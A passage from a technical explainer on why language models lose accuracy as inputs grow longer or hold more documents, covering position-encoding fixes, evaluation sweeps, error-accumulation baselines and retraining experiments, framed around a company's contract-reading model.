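| Llama 3.1 8B | InfiniteBench | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | InfiniteBench | 45.3 | 56.9 |

RULER is a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding needles, tracing variables and counting words, run here with inputs of 128K tokens. InfiniteBench mixes artificial tasks with more realistic ones. The gains behind the averages differ widely between tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 70% of the total gain on InfiniteBench came from one retrieval task, looking up the value for a given key. The score on that task rose from 2.2 to 76.1, while the score on English question answering rose only from 13.7 to 16.7. The company's users ask for facts in documents, so their questions probably fall between these two tasks.

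STRING involves no training, so when it raised accuracy, the models must already have had the ability to find and use the distant text, and the original distances must have been interfering with that ability. A general lack of skill therefore can't explain the part of the drop that STRING recovered. Retraining on more long texts couldn't have ruled out that explanation, even if accuracy had risen, because the new texts might have taught the models to search better or to ignore distractions. The experiment doesn't yet show that the distances interfered because they were rare.

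### Other explanations for the gain

For the larger models, nobody outside the developers can check how rare the distances were in training. An and colleagues point out that the data used for Llama 3.1's long-context training are unknown. The 128K length for Qwen2 72B is also its developer's own figure, so some of the model's gain may come from replacing distances that never appeared in its training.

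The paper's own comparisons also complicate the diagnosis, because avoiding rare distances was evidently not enough. An and colleagues tested three earlier methods, ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, which replace large distances with smaller ones in different ways from STRING. They set each method to use only the first two-thirds of the trained distances, so all three avoided the rare ones, as STRING does. On the needle test the methods averaged 67.3, 69.6 and 73.1, against 67.8 for the unmodified models. On RULER, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with each of the three than without them. One plausible reason is that some of these methods discard information about position. ReRoPE gives every token beyond a cutoff the same distance, and Self-Extend gives whole groups of neighboring tokens the same position. STRING keeps neighboring tokens one step apart even when they are far away, so the model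 can still tell which of two words came first.

Another possibility is that RoPE works poorly at long distances however often the model was trained on them. RoPE combines rotations at many speeds. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, give a typical setup in which the fastest rotation completes more than 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens while the slowest completes about a hundredth of one. The fast rotations help a model distinguish neighboring positions, but they also make its attention scores fluctuate with distance, so a query may score a relevant word above an irrelevant one at one distance and below it at another. The slow rotations keep the ranking stable but hardly change from one position to the next. Wu and colleagues' proof, which does not involve how often each distance was trained, shows that under certain conditions there is a context length beyond which a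 given comparison must have one problem or the other.

They then strengthened or weakened the fast rotations in selected parts of two models, again without retraining. Accuracy rose in 63% of 49 test settings for Qwen3-8B and in 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points respectively. These gains are somewhat inflated because they tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best. The results still show that adjusting the position signal can help without replacing any rare distance with a frequent one. STRING shortens the range of distances a model uses, so part of its benefit could come from the geometry that Wu and colleagues describe.

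A single count per distance may also be too coarse. In *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3 8B, which has a trained length of 8K, and raised the largest distance for one group of rotation speeds at a time while holding the other groups at half the trained length. The model still worked when the fastest or slowest groups went past 8K, but accuracy collapsed as soon as a middle group did. Position frequency can't explain this difference, because each distance has the same frequency for every group. The difference probably arises because a fast rotation has already passed through all its angles in short texts and a slow one barely moves even in long texts, so only the middle speeds produce angles that are new to the model. A better count might therefore track angles at each speed instead of distances.

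### What later experiments add

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) independently reproduced STRING's benefit in *LaMPE*. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, STRING raised the average score on seven InfiniteBench tasks from 54.8 to 60.7. Their own method, which compresses long distances but keeps them in order, reached 62.9. They also varied how much of the trained range of distances Llama 2 and Llama 3 could use on books. Prediction error increased substantially once the models used distances beyond three-quarters of the pretraining window, which is roughly where An and colleagues place the rarely trained distances. Using too little of the range also raised the error, because it squeezes many tokens into few distances. The best fraction of the range to use changed with the length of the input.

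The room for improvement is sometimes small. On a four-needle test at 128K tokens, Lu and colleagues found that unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 94.25%, and their method raised this to 97.25%. An and colleagues had measured 66.0% for the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The two studies may have used different prompts and scoring, but instruction training may also have fixed much of the weakness, or taught the model to show an ability it already had. The company should measure the drop in the exact model it uses before blaming position frequency.

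*Shuffle the Context* (2026) found that its baseline model, which had ordinary long-context training, did worst when the relevant text was in the middle of the input. It did better when the text was at the start, where the distances to the question are longest and rarest. If rarity were the whole explanation, the model should have done worst at the start. The paper then varied the position numbers during training and trained the model to give consistent predictions anyway. This improved long-range retrieval, most clearly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and less in Qwen-3-4B, which was already near the maximum score on several tasks. The result supports the view that models rely too heavily on exact positions, but it can't separate the effect of rare distances from that of other problems with the position signal.

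The most direct test would keep the training length fixed and change only how often the model needs information from each position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports such an experiment on search models, which rank documents by how well they match a query. The researchers trained versions of each model with the relevant passage mostly at one end of the document, and a version with the passage spread evenly over all positions. For all eight models, even training reduced the dependence on position by 57% to 87% compared with the worst uneven training. GPT-2-medium's score for position sensitivity, where lower is better, fell from 0.592 to 0.080. This is good evidence that the distribution of positions in training can cause a bias. But the experiment varied the passage's position in the document, which is only loosely related to the distance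 between two tokens, and search models do not have to write an answer. An and colleagues left the corresponding experiment, training language models with evenly distributed distances, for future work.

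## Measuring performance as the number of inputs grows

The training table and the position counts show the company's engineers where the model had little training. To find where its accuracy falls, they still have to test it on bundles of increasing size, a procedure researchers call a sweep. They also need to estimate how far accuracy would fall in a model with no gap in its training, because some questions get harder with every added document.

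### Running the sweep

The test sizes should cover the training range and go past it. In the invented example, the largest bundle in the company's training table had 20 documents, so 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 60 are sensible sizes to test. Some of these have thousands of training examples, some have very few, and the last three have none.

The engineers should test both lookup questions, which need only one document (such as when the lease ends), and tally questions, which need every document (such as how many contracts expire this year). They should plot the results for each kind separately.

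If the larger bundles contain harder documents, the engineers will mistake difficulty for an effect of size. They can guard against this by nesting the bundles, so that the 20-document bundle contains the 10-document bundle plus ten more. Levy and colleagues nested their sets of 2 to 20 passages in this way. They also asked every question without any passages. The models scored between 0.01 and 0.05 out of 1, so they were not answering from memory. For tally questions, the engineers can first give the model each document alone and keep only the documents it reads correctly.

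The wording of the prompt should stay the same throughout a sweep. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. With a full-length input of 272,000 tokens, ChatGPT-5-mini found 89% of the facts, but only 72% when the prompt also told it to say when an answer was not in the text. An engineer who added such an instruction halfway through a sweep could easily mistake the drop for an effect of bundle size.

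At each size, the engineers need many different bundles, each in several orders, and they should report a confidence interval with every result. If a model gets 21 of 30 bundles right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 52% to 83%. With 70 of 100 right, it runs from 60% to 78%. Thirty bundles per size are therefore enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate decline.

Several questions about one bundle do not count as independent tests. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili compared two ways of scattering ten facts through a text. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the ends and none when most were near the middle. They calculated odds of about 1 in 100,000 that this was chance. But they ran only one quiz for each arrangement and prompt, so the ten answers in a quiz may share a single cause. The company's engineers should treat the bundle as the unit when they compute confidence intervals.

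Evaluators should also record unusable answers separately from wrong ones. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave models 2,000 items at a time and asked which of two labels was more common. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a usable answer in only 11% of runs, often because it reached the limit of 20,000 output tokens. It was right in 79% of the usable runs but only 9% of all runs. Raising the limit to 100,000 tokens for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cut the share of unusable answers from 34% to 1% and raised accuracy over all runs from 50% to 73%, while accuracy among usable answers hardly changed. A limit on output length can therefore cause part of the apparent difficulty with many items.

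### How far accuracy would fall anyway

Suppose the model reads the end date of any one contract correctly with probability p. Suppose also that its mistakes on different contracts are independent, and that its answer is right only if all n readings are right. The probability of two correct readings is then p × p, and the probability of n correct readings is p to the power n. This is the error-accumulation baseline:

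| Accuracy on one item (p) | 20 items | 40 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |

A model that is 99% accurate on single contracts gets only 67% of 40-contract tallies right, although it reads each contract as well as before. The same would be true of a model trained on equal numbers of bundles of every size, so accuracy can fall steeply without any distribution shift. The answer to a lookup question depends on reading only one contract correctly, so the baseline stays at 99% however many contracts the bundle holds, and a fall needs another explanation.

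The steepness of the curve also helps show whether accumulated mistakes explain the drop. Under the formula, the number of items must grow about sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.99, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% between 22 and 160 items. If the company's model falls that far between 20 and 30 documents, accumulated mistakes can't be the whole reason.

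Establishing a high value of p takes many tests. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has about a 5% chance of reading 300 documents without a mistake. After 300 correct readings, the engineers can therefore rule out only values below about 99%, and the baseline for 100 documents could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. To rule out values below 99.9%, they would need about 3,000 readings without a mistake.

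A more direct method is to have the model list its reading of every document along with the total. The engineers can then calculate the accuracy per document at each bundle size. If it stays at 99% while the totals get worse, the totals are falling because errors accumulate over more documents. If it drops from 99% to 95% once bundles pass 20 documents, something about the larger bundles is making the model read worse. Asking for the list changes the task somewhat because it gives the model written steps to work from, so the engineers should also run the sweep without it.

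### When the formula misleads

The formula underestimates accuracy on whole bundles when mistakes cluster. Suppose 90% of the bundles are clean text that the model always reads correctly, and 10% are poor scans in which it reads each document correctly 90% of the time. Its average accuracy per document is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will read 67% of 40-document bundles without a mistake. The actual share is just over 90%, because all the mistakes fall in the poorly scanned bundles.

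Mistakes can also cancel out. If the model misses one expiring contract and wrongly counts another, the total is still right. Suppose that 20 of 40 contracts expire this year and p is 0.9. The model reads all 40 correctly only 1.5% of the time, but its total is right about 21% of the time. With p at 0.99, cancellation makes little difference because two mistakes in one bundle are rare. The model reads all 40 correctly 67% of the time, and its total is right 70% of the time.

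Questions about a majority are an extreme case. In the experiment with 2,000 items, 1,100 had one label and 900 the other. Chen and colleagues calculated that a model judging each item independently with 90% accuracy would assign the more common label to 1,080 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The model would get the majority wrong only if that count fell to 1,000 or below, about six standard deviations under the average, which has a chance of around one in a billion. The chance of it judging all 2,000 items correctly is practically zero. The engineers therefore have to work out a baseline for each type of question.

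The formula can also be too optimistic, since it assumes that the model adds up its readings correctly and does not skip any documents.

### Sixteen models and up to 2,000 items

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of multi-item tasks that follows much of this procedure. They gave sixteen models sets of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 items, drawing five random samples at each size. They stopped at 200 for news articles, which are much longer. Each of the eight tasks required an exact total. In one, the models had to add up the answers to arithmetic questions. In the other seven, they had to count odd numbers, positive film reviews, technology articles, English paragraphs, names of people, uses of the word "women" or paragraphs in which "apple" means the company.

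To keep difficulty fixed, the researchers used only items that models had solved when given one at a time. They ran this check on nine of the sixteen models and expected the other seven to do about as well, since those seven were generally stronger on the larger sets.

Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 got 81.8% of the totals right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, 37.7%. With 1,000 or more items, no model exceeded 40%, and at 2,000 all were below 20%. The baseline explains more of this drop than one might expect. If a model misjudges 0.08% of items, the formula gives a success rate of 20% at 2,000 items. The check required only one correct answer per item, which is not enough to establish an error rate that low.

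The types of failure suggest that accumulation was only part of the cause. In a second version of the test, twelve of the models had to give an answer for each item as well as the total. Grok 4 Fast made at least one item-level mistake in 22% of its runs. Those runs averaged 117 wrong items, and that many mistakes in one run are unlikely to be independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash made item-level mistakes in 13% of its runs, which averaged between five and six wrong items. Above 100 items, the model got both the items and the addition wrong in roughly 25% to 45% of failures. At 2,000 items, the researchers' software failed to read nearly 30% of the outputs.

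In 171 of 4,620 runs, almost all with 500 items or more, the model answered for only the first few items. Only 27 of these replies explicitly suggested splitting the work into batches. GPT-5 Nano's replies mentioned difficulty in 19 of its 28 such runs, but most models' replies contained no warning. A company can't rely on the reply to show that the model was given too many documents, so its own software should check that the reply covers every one.

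Because the study did not examine training data, it shows a drop but not its cause.

### Number of items or length of text?

The March study is also the main evidence that the number of items matters more than the length of the prompt. Its overall correlations with success (−0.61 for number of items, −0.37 for length) are hard to compare because prompts with more items are usually longer. But when the researchers held the number of items fixed, the correlation between length and success stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. The padding test also supports this conclusion, but its padding was the same few sentences about grass, sky and sun, repeated seven times between labels marking them as irrelevant. A model can probably ignore such text more easily than a contract's appendix.

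Du and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2025. Across their single-problem tests, adding filler lowered accuracy by between 13.9% and 85%. In most of these tests, the filler separated the facts from the question, and that distance might have caused the drop. They therefore also tested blank space placed before the facts, which kept the facts right next to the question. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 17% for Mistral-7B, a loss that the distance between facts and question can't explain.

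The experiment by Levy and colleagues, which held total length fixed, supports a separate effect of the number of documents. The three designs differ in several ways:

| Experiment | What increased | What stayed fixed | What the answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (padding test) | Tokens per item, from 136 to 326 | Number of items | Every item |
| Du and colleagues | Filler, up to 30,000 tokens | One problem | All the facts of that problem |
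| Levy and colleagues | Passages, from 2–4 to 20 | Total length | Two to four passages |

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between the models. Du and colleagues found their largest and most consistent losses in two small open models, while Chen and colleagues included much stronger ones. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether a film review is positive takes one easy judgment, while a mathematics problem takes several dependent steps. Levy and colleagues changed the mix of text along with the number of passages, because they replaced passages from many articles with longer extracts from a few. Random passages did not have the same harmful effect, so the 5% to 10% loss in this study may come from having many similar sources rather than from the number of passages.

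Varying both quantities together is a better way to reconcile the results. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid between 1 and 20 short records in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked twelve models or pairs of models to count them. Each record gave a city's score in an invented audit. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first, and every combination of count and length had 30 trials.

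When the models answered without written reasoning, accuracy fell as the number of records grew, even in short texts. At 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average over the whole range, but accuracy still fell when many records were spread through a long text.

Shan and colleagues found that a version of the error-accumulation formula closely matched the results with reasoning. It assumes that the chance of missing a record depends on the length of the text, and it adds a small chance of failure that does not depend on the number of records. They fitted the formula to the median results, leaving out one count at a time, and it explained 92% of the variation at the counts left out. They point out that a good fit doesn't prove that the mistakes were independent. They also inferred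 the error rate from final answers rather than observing it directly.

One of their models, Ministral 3 8B, shows how the two effects combine. With five records and written reasoning, it was right in 96.7% of trials at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 20,000. If we ignore the constant chance of failure, this implies an accuracy per record of about 99.3% in the short text and 93.1% in the long one. For 20 records, the formula then predicts 87% and 24%:

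| Length of text | 5 records (measured) | 20 records (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 96.7% | 87% |
| 20,000 tokens | 70% | 24% |

The longer text lowers the score by 27 points with five records and by 63 points with 20. On this account, length makes each reading less accurate and having more items compounds the loss, so the effect of each depends on the other. This would also help explain why padding had so little effect in the March study, where it made the items only 2.4 times as long. Shan and colleagues made their texts 20 times as long. The company's engineers should therefore test short and long documents at each bundle size before deciding which limit to set.

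### The order of the items

In the March study, Chen and colleagues also shuffled one sample at each size twice more and found that order made little difference. Order mattered much more in their October study, in which fifteen models had to name the more common of two labels among 2,000 items. The five tasks included judging sentiment and deciding whether "java" meant the island or the programming language. The researchers arranged the same items in seven ways. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst arrangement was at least 40 percentage points for every model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40 and Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B A4B at about 90.

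The models generally did best when all the items with the majority label came first. Over half of the models in the main comparison did worst when those items were in the middle. Order mattered even with 100 items, and the performance gap between orders tended to widen as the sets grew and the two labels became more evenly balanced.

The two studies are compatible. Randomly shuffling a list mixes the labels throughout, so a model that uses only the first 200 items still has a representative sample. If the list is sorted by label, the first 200 items all have the same label, and the model may answer as if the whole list did.

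The written reasoning of four models suggests that they often worked from a sample. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, it mainly covered consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled the first 500 items, noticed that the two labels alternated, checked the last hundred and declared a tie. The extra items that gave one label the majority were in the part it had not checked. The reasoning covered nearly all the items when there were 100 or 200, but less than 20% of them when there were 2,000. Written reasoning can leave out some of what a model computes, so the true coverage may be higher. But the errors depended on the order of the items, as one would expect if the models had skipped some.

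The drop in performance is larger than accumulated mistakes would explain. A baseline that judged each item independently with 90% accuracy was nearly perfect on this task, but most of the models scored between 55% and 82% on their usable answers. Telling the models to process every item, or to work through the items in groups within the same prompt, did not reliably help.

Customers' files usually arrive sorted by date or document type. If the company's engineers test only shuffled bundles, they may miss an effect of file order that their users will encounter every day. They should test the usual order, its reverse and at least one random order, and report the worst result along with the average.

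### Newer models and easier tasks

More recent models also lose count, some much sooner than others. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols in a string, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Between groups of models released in different years, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold while the typical context window grew about 80-fold.

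Accuracy fell much more suddenly than the error-accumulation baseline predicts. For a typical model, it dropped from above 80% to below 20% as the number of symbols grew by about a tenth of the model's capacity. For a model with a capacity of 50, that is about 5 more symbols, whereas the baseline predicts that the same drop would take about 100. The wrong answers also had a pattern. When Gemini 3.7 Flash failed beyond its limit, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases. Engineers can find such patterns if they record the size of each error, not only whether the answer is right.

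A single sweep can mislead here too. Dai and Fan found that sweeps of the same model could differ by 20% to 30%. The symbols used also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§). Commas are far more common in ordinary text, so familiarity from training might be part of the reason, but Dai and Fan did not test this.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with written reasoning on and off. Reasoning made no difference to the median capacity, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. Shan and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains. The likely reason, which Dai and Fan also suggest, is that a model can keep a written tally only if it can tell the items apart. It can list city records such as Seoul and Beijing and check which ones it has already counted, but it can't do this with repeated letter "a"s because they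 look the same. Contracts have names and dates, so the company's tally questions are closer to the city records.

Models count well when the list is short and the items are clearly laid out. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters (the smallest size tested), 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. The models Shan and colleagues tested did far worse with 20 records when they answered immediately, but they first had to find the records in other text.

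The drop in performance also depends on the form of the answer. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested models on collections of social media posts. Errors in numerical answers grew for every type of model once there were more than 500 posts. Over the same range, performance on yes-or-no questions declined only slightly for closed models and large open ones, but fell sharply for smaller open models. A model can misread many posts and still answer a yes-or-no question correctly, but those mistakes will usually make an exact number wrong.

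*Overwhelmed by Choice* tested models on a simple task, picking the right answer from lists of up to 640 candidates. Accuracy fell steadily as the lists grew.

Step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism raised accuracy in some of the tests in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), but accuracy still fell with every method as the number of inputs grew. A lookup question becomes a choice among many candidates when a customer's file holds many versions of the same contract.

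A much longer input may do no harm when the right passage is easy to recognize. In tests by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the inserted facts at its full length of one million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 found 99% at 128,000. But Claude Haiku 4.5 found only 68% at 175,000 tokens, compared with its average of 79% across all the lengths tested. The company may find that its model answers lookup questions reliably with 60 documents but gets tallies wrong with 15. If so, each kind of question needs its own document limit.

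## Testing whether missing training data caused the drop

The company's engineers now know roughly the bundle size at which accuracy falls and the size at which the training examples ran out. Even if the two sizes match, missing examples may not have caused the drop, because large bundles also contain more irrelevant text and more chances for a mistake. To find out, the engineers have to retrain the model with more large bundles (or fewer), keep everything else the same, and see whether accuracy starts to fall at a different size.

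### Designing the test

The largest bundle in the company's training data has 20 documents, so the engineers first build some with 40. They then train four versions of the model from the same starting point. Each version gets 10,000 training bundles, but the engineers replace 0, 5, 50 or 500 of the small ones (one to five documents) with 40-document bundles.

The new bundles should reuse documents from the existing training data. If they contained new contracts, the version trained on 500 of these bundles would learn from a wider range of contracts as well as larger bundles, and the engineers couldn't tell which had helped.

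The versions also need equal training compute. A 40-document bundle has about 20,000 tokens and a three-document bundle about 1,500, so 500 replacements add roughly 9 million tokens to a dataset of about 24 million. An improvement could then come from the extra training alone. The engineers can prevent this by giving the other versions extra passes over small bundles until all four have used the same compute. All four also need the same maximum sequence length, high enough that the trainer doesn't truncate the new bundles.

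Two training runs on identical data can give different results, so the engineers should train each version several times with different random seeds. They should then test every version on new bundles of 3, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 documents. With 400 test bundles at each size and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two versions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

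A fifth version is worth adding because it needs no new data. The engineers replace all 700 training bundles that have more than 10 documents with smaller ones. If training coverage sets the limit, accuracy should now start to fall soon after 10 documents. This helps check the other versions, because a gain from adding large bundles could come from the model getting better at ignoring irrelevant contracts. That improvement is unlikely to explain a drop that moves down to 10 documents when the training range does.

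### What each result would suggest

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at 40 documents rises as the number of large bundles grows, and small bundles stay the same | Missing coverage caused at least part of the drop |
| Accuracy jumps with the first 5 large bundles and then levels off | The model already had the skill and needed only a few examples to apply it |
| Accuracy rises by a similar amount at every size | Large bundles are better practice in general |
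| Lookups improve, but tallies stay at the error-accumulation baseline | Missing coverage hurt lookups, and accumulated mistakes limit tallies |
| Nothing changes, even with 500 large bundles | Another cause, or a fault in the new bundles |

The results at 30 and 60 documents show how far the improvement extends. If accuracy recovers at 40 but not at 30, the model has learned something specific to that size, and the company would need training examples at many sizes.

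The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. The engineers may have written unnatural questions or always put the answer in the same place. Before they rule out missing coverage, they should check that the model does well on large bundles from its own training data, because if it fails on those, it never learned from them.

### Strings and sentences of an unfamiliar length

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, ran an early and unusually clear test of this kind. They trained small transformers to edit strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. Each model learned one operation from 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 symbols, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right:

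| Operation | 0 to 10 symbols | 11 to 15 (trained) | 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

Difficulty can't explain this pattern. Accuracy fell on both longer and shorter strings, even though copying 16 symbols is hardly more difficult than copying 15, and copying eight is easier. The model had learned to copy strings of certain lengths rather than strings of any length.

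The researchers then sorted a large English-Czech translation corpus by the length of the Czech sentence, in bands of ten tokens, and trained a separate model on each band up to 71–80 tokens. On every test band, the two best models were the one trained on the matching band and one trained on the whole corpus. The shortest band had 30.9 million sentence pairs, while the longest had only 0.4 million. This lack of data could have weakened the models trained on long sentences, but it can't explain why the model trained on the shortest band, which had the most data, did badly on long sentences.

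The models' translations also tended toward the lengths in their training data. Models trained on short sentences wrote translations that were too short. The model trained on the longest band wrote translations up to ten times too long when translating the shortest sentences.

Variš and Bojar also found a partial repair. They trained new models on short sentence pairs joined end to end until the Czech side had 51 to 60 tokens. Joining two or three medium-length sentences worked about as well as using real sentences of that length. Joining about six very short ones worked much less well, and that model began to fall behind on test sentences of more than 40 tokens. They suggest that it had never learned to connect words more than about ten tokens apart. The company's engineers may have a similar problem if they build large bundles by merging small ones, because a merged bundle whose question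 concerns one original file gives the model no practice at combining facts from all 40 documents.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the company's problem, because the output grew along with the input, and Variš and Bojar attribute the drop to the length of the output. The end date of a lease, by contrast, is equally short whether the bundle holds 4 documents or 40.

### Answers that are right until they stop

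An exact-match score doesn't show how an answer went wrong, so Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, recorded whether each answer was too short or too long, and whether it was correct up to the point where it stopped. They trained very small transformers to copy a string made up of two letters, reverse it, or replace each letter with the other. The training strings were 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters long.

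Nearly every answer was wrong once the strings were longer than any in training. But when the task was copying or swapping, most answers were correct up to the point where they stopped. The models had learned the operation and also learned to stop at a familiar length. To check whether the usual end marker caused the early stopping, the researchers trained other models to fill the rest of each answer with visible padding letters. Those models also switched to padding too early.

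Results on shorter strings were better than in 2021. Models trained only to copy or only to swap often made no mistakes on them, though usually only after accuracy within the training range had stopped improving. Models trained on all three tasks at once failed on shorter strings unless their answers included the padding. No model learned to reverse strings outside its training range. The harm from missing coverage can therefore vary widely with the task and with what else the model is learning.

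The company's engineers can use the same method with a request for 40 end dates. If the model gets the first 20 right and stops, it can read the documents but has learned to write short lists. If it writes 40 dates and many are wrong, the engineers need to look for a different problem.

### A limit on the length of answers

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, removed long examples from the training data of a much larger model. They had tested eight models and found that none wrote much more than 2,000 words, even when the instructions asked for 10,000. To find out why, they took about 180,000 chat examples, removed all answers above a certain length, and fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter model GLM-4-9B on the rest:

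| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because their datasets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or roughly 3,400, yet the limit doubled. The total amount of training is therefore unlikely to explain the change. GLM-4-9B accepts up to 128,000 tokens and had processed much longer texts in pretraining, but fine-tuning still imposed a limit.

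*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as reporting that only 0.1% of chat fine-tuning data has answers above 2,000 words. The original paper gives this figure indirectly, by reporting that the 2,000-word limit kept 99.9% of the examples. The limit therefore removed about 180 examples, or between 90 and 270 allowing for rounding. The figure describes a subset of one developer's data, and other chat datasets may differ.

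Bai and colleagues then added the missing training data, 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, and the model began to write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. They also scored how closely each answer's length matched the requested length, from 0 (less than a third or more than four times the request) to 100. For requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the score rose from 0 to 80.3.

A different set of 6,000 long examples did not raise the score for the longest requests, which stayed at 0. The researchers made this set by taking long texts from pretraining data and having a model write an instruction to fit each one. They attribute the failure to the poor quality of the texts and to instructions that did not resemble what users ask for. An engineer who tried only this set would have wrongly concluded that missing long examples were not the problem.

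The paper by Chen and Wang's group adds evidence on how many examples are enough. From the 6,000 successful examples, they removed those that did not state a required length or whose answers missed it badly, which left 666. After training on these and about 13,000 general examples, the chat version of GLM-4-9B scored 77.4 for length across all requests. Bai and colleagues had reached 78.6 with all 6,000 long examples and 180,000 general ones. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, training on the 666 examples alone raised the length score from 48.9 to 70.4, while training on the full 6,000 mixed with an equal number of general examples raised it only to 52.8.

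The filter used the same formula as the test, so it selected for high test scores, and other measures might show a smaller advantage. Still, the number of long examples was clearly a poor guide to their effect. The company may gain more from training on 50 realistic 40-document bundles than on 500 carelessly made ones.

### Reasoning trained at a single length

More recent experiments apply the same test to written reasoning (chain of thought). In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters. A typical problem was to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then move the first letter to the end. The model wrote down the result of the first step, then the answer.

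All the training strings had four letters. The models solved every four-letter problem in the test and none with two, three, five or six letters. On one five-letter problem, the model wrote TYYV instead of the correct answer, TYYDV.

The paper reports the edit distance of the models' answers, which is the share of letters that someone would have to add, remove or change to correct them. The average was 0.20 for five-letter problems and 0.33 for six-letter ones. These are about the lowest averages that four-letter answers could get, since such answers are missing one letter in five or two in six. The models apparently applied both steps correctly to most letters and failed on the length, much as the copying models did. This gives some reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that imitates patterns in the training data.

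The design also did not require the models to vary the length of their output, since a model that always writes four letters makes no mistakes in training. When Zhao and colleagues prepared the training text as segments of various lengths, results at other lengths improved. Padding every example to the same length did not help.

The paper's mathematical argument doesn't settle whether missing training data caused the drop either. It proves that the average error in use is at most the training error, plus 2BΔ, plus a small term for sampling. B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If a test length never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the limit on the average error is at least 2B. But the error can't exceed B, so the theorem gives no information about lengths that are missing from training. An upper limit also can't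 show that a model must fail.

The results from small models trained on letters may also not apply to large models trained on language. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial problems may miss much of the complexity of natural language, but they did repeat the test on larger models, fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on problems with exactly two steps. Both then solved every two-step problem but no one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA3 solved none and Qwen3 solved 0.26%. The fine-tuning was intensive, with about 3 million training sequences (counting repeats), all in one format. Fine-tuning on the company's 10,000 bundles might leave more of a model's earlier flexibility intact.

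### Reinforcement learning needs some initial success

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, tested whether this can make up for missing training data. They pretrained models of about 45 million parameters on 67 million short strings. The task was to replace each character with another according to a fixed rule. They then gave the models brief supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

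When pretraining included only strings of five and six characters, accuracy on seven-character strings was 0%. It was still 0% after reinforcement learning, even when the practice problems all had seven characters. Reinforcement learning helped once pretraining included some seven-character strings. The largest gain was 21%, when these strings made up 12.5% of the pretraining data, and larger shares led to smaller gains.

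The paper explains this with a formula. Let Q be the probability that the model answers correctly before reinforcement learning, and let a be the factor by which training multiplies the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. The probability of a correct answer afterwards is

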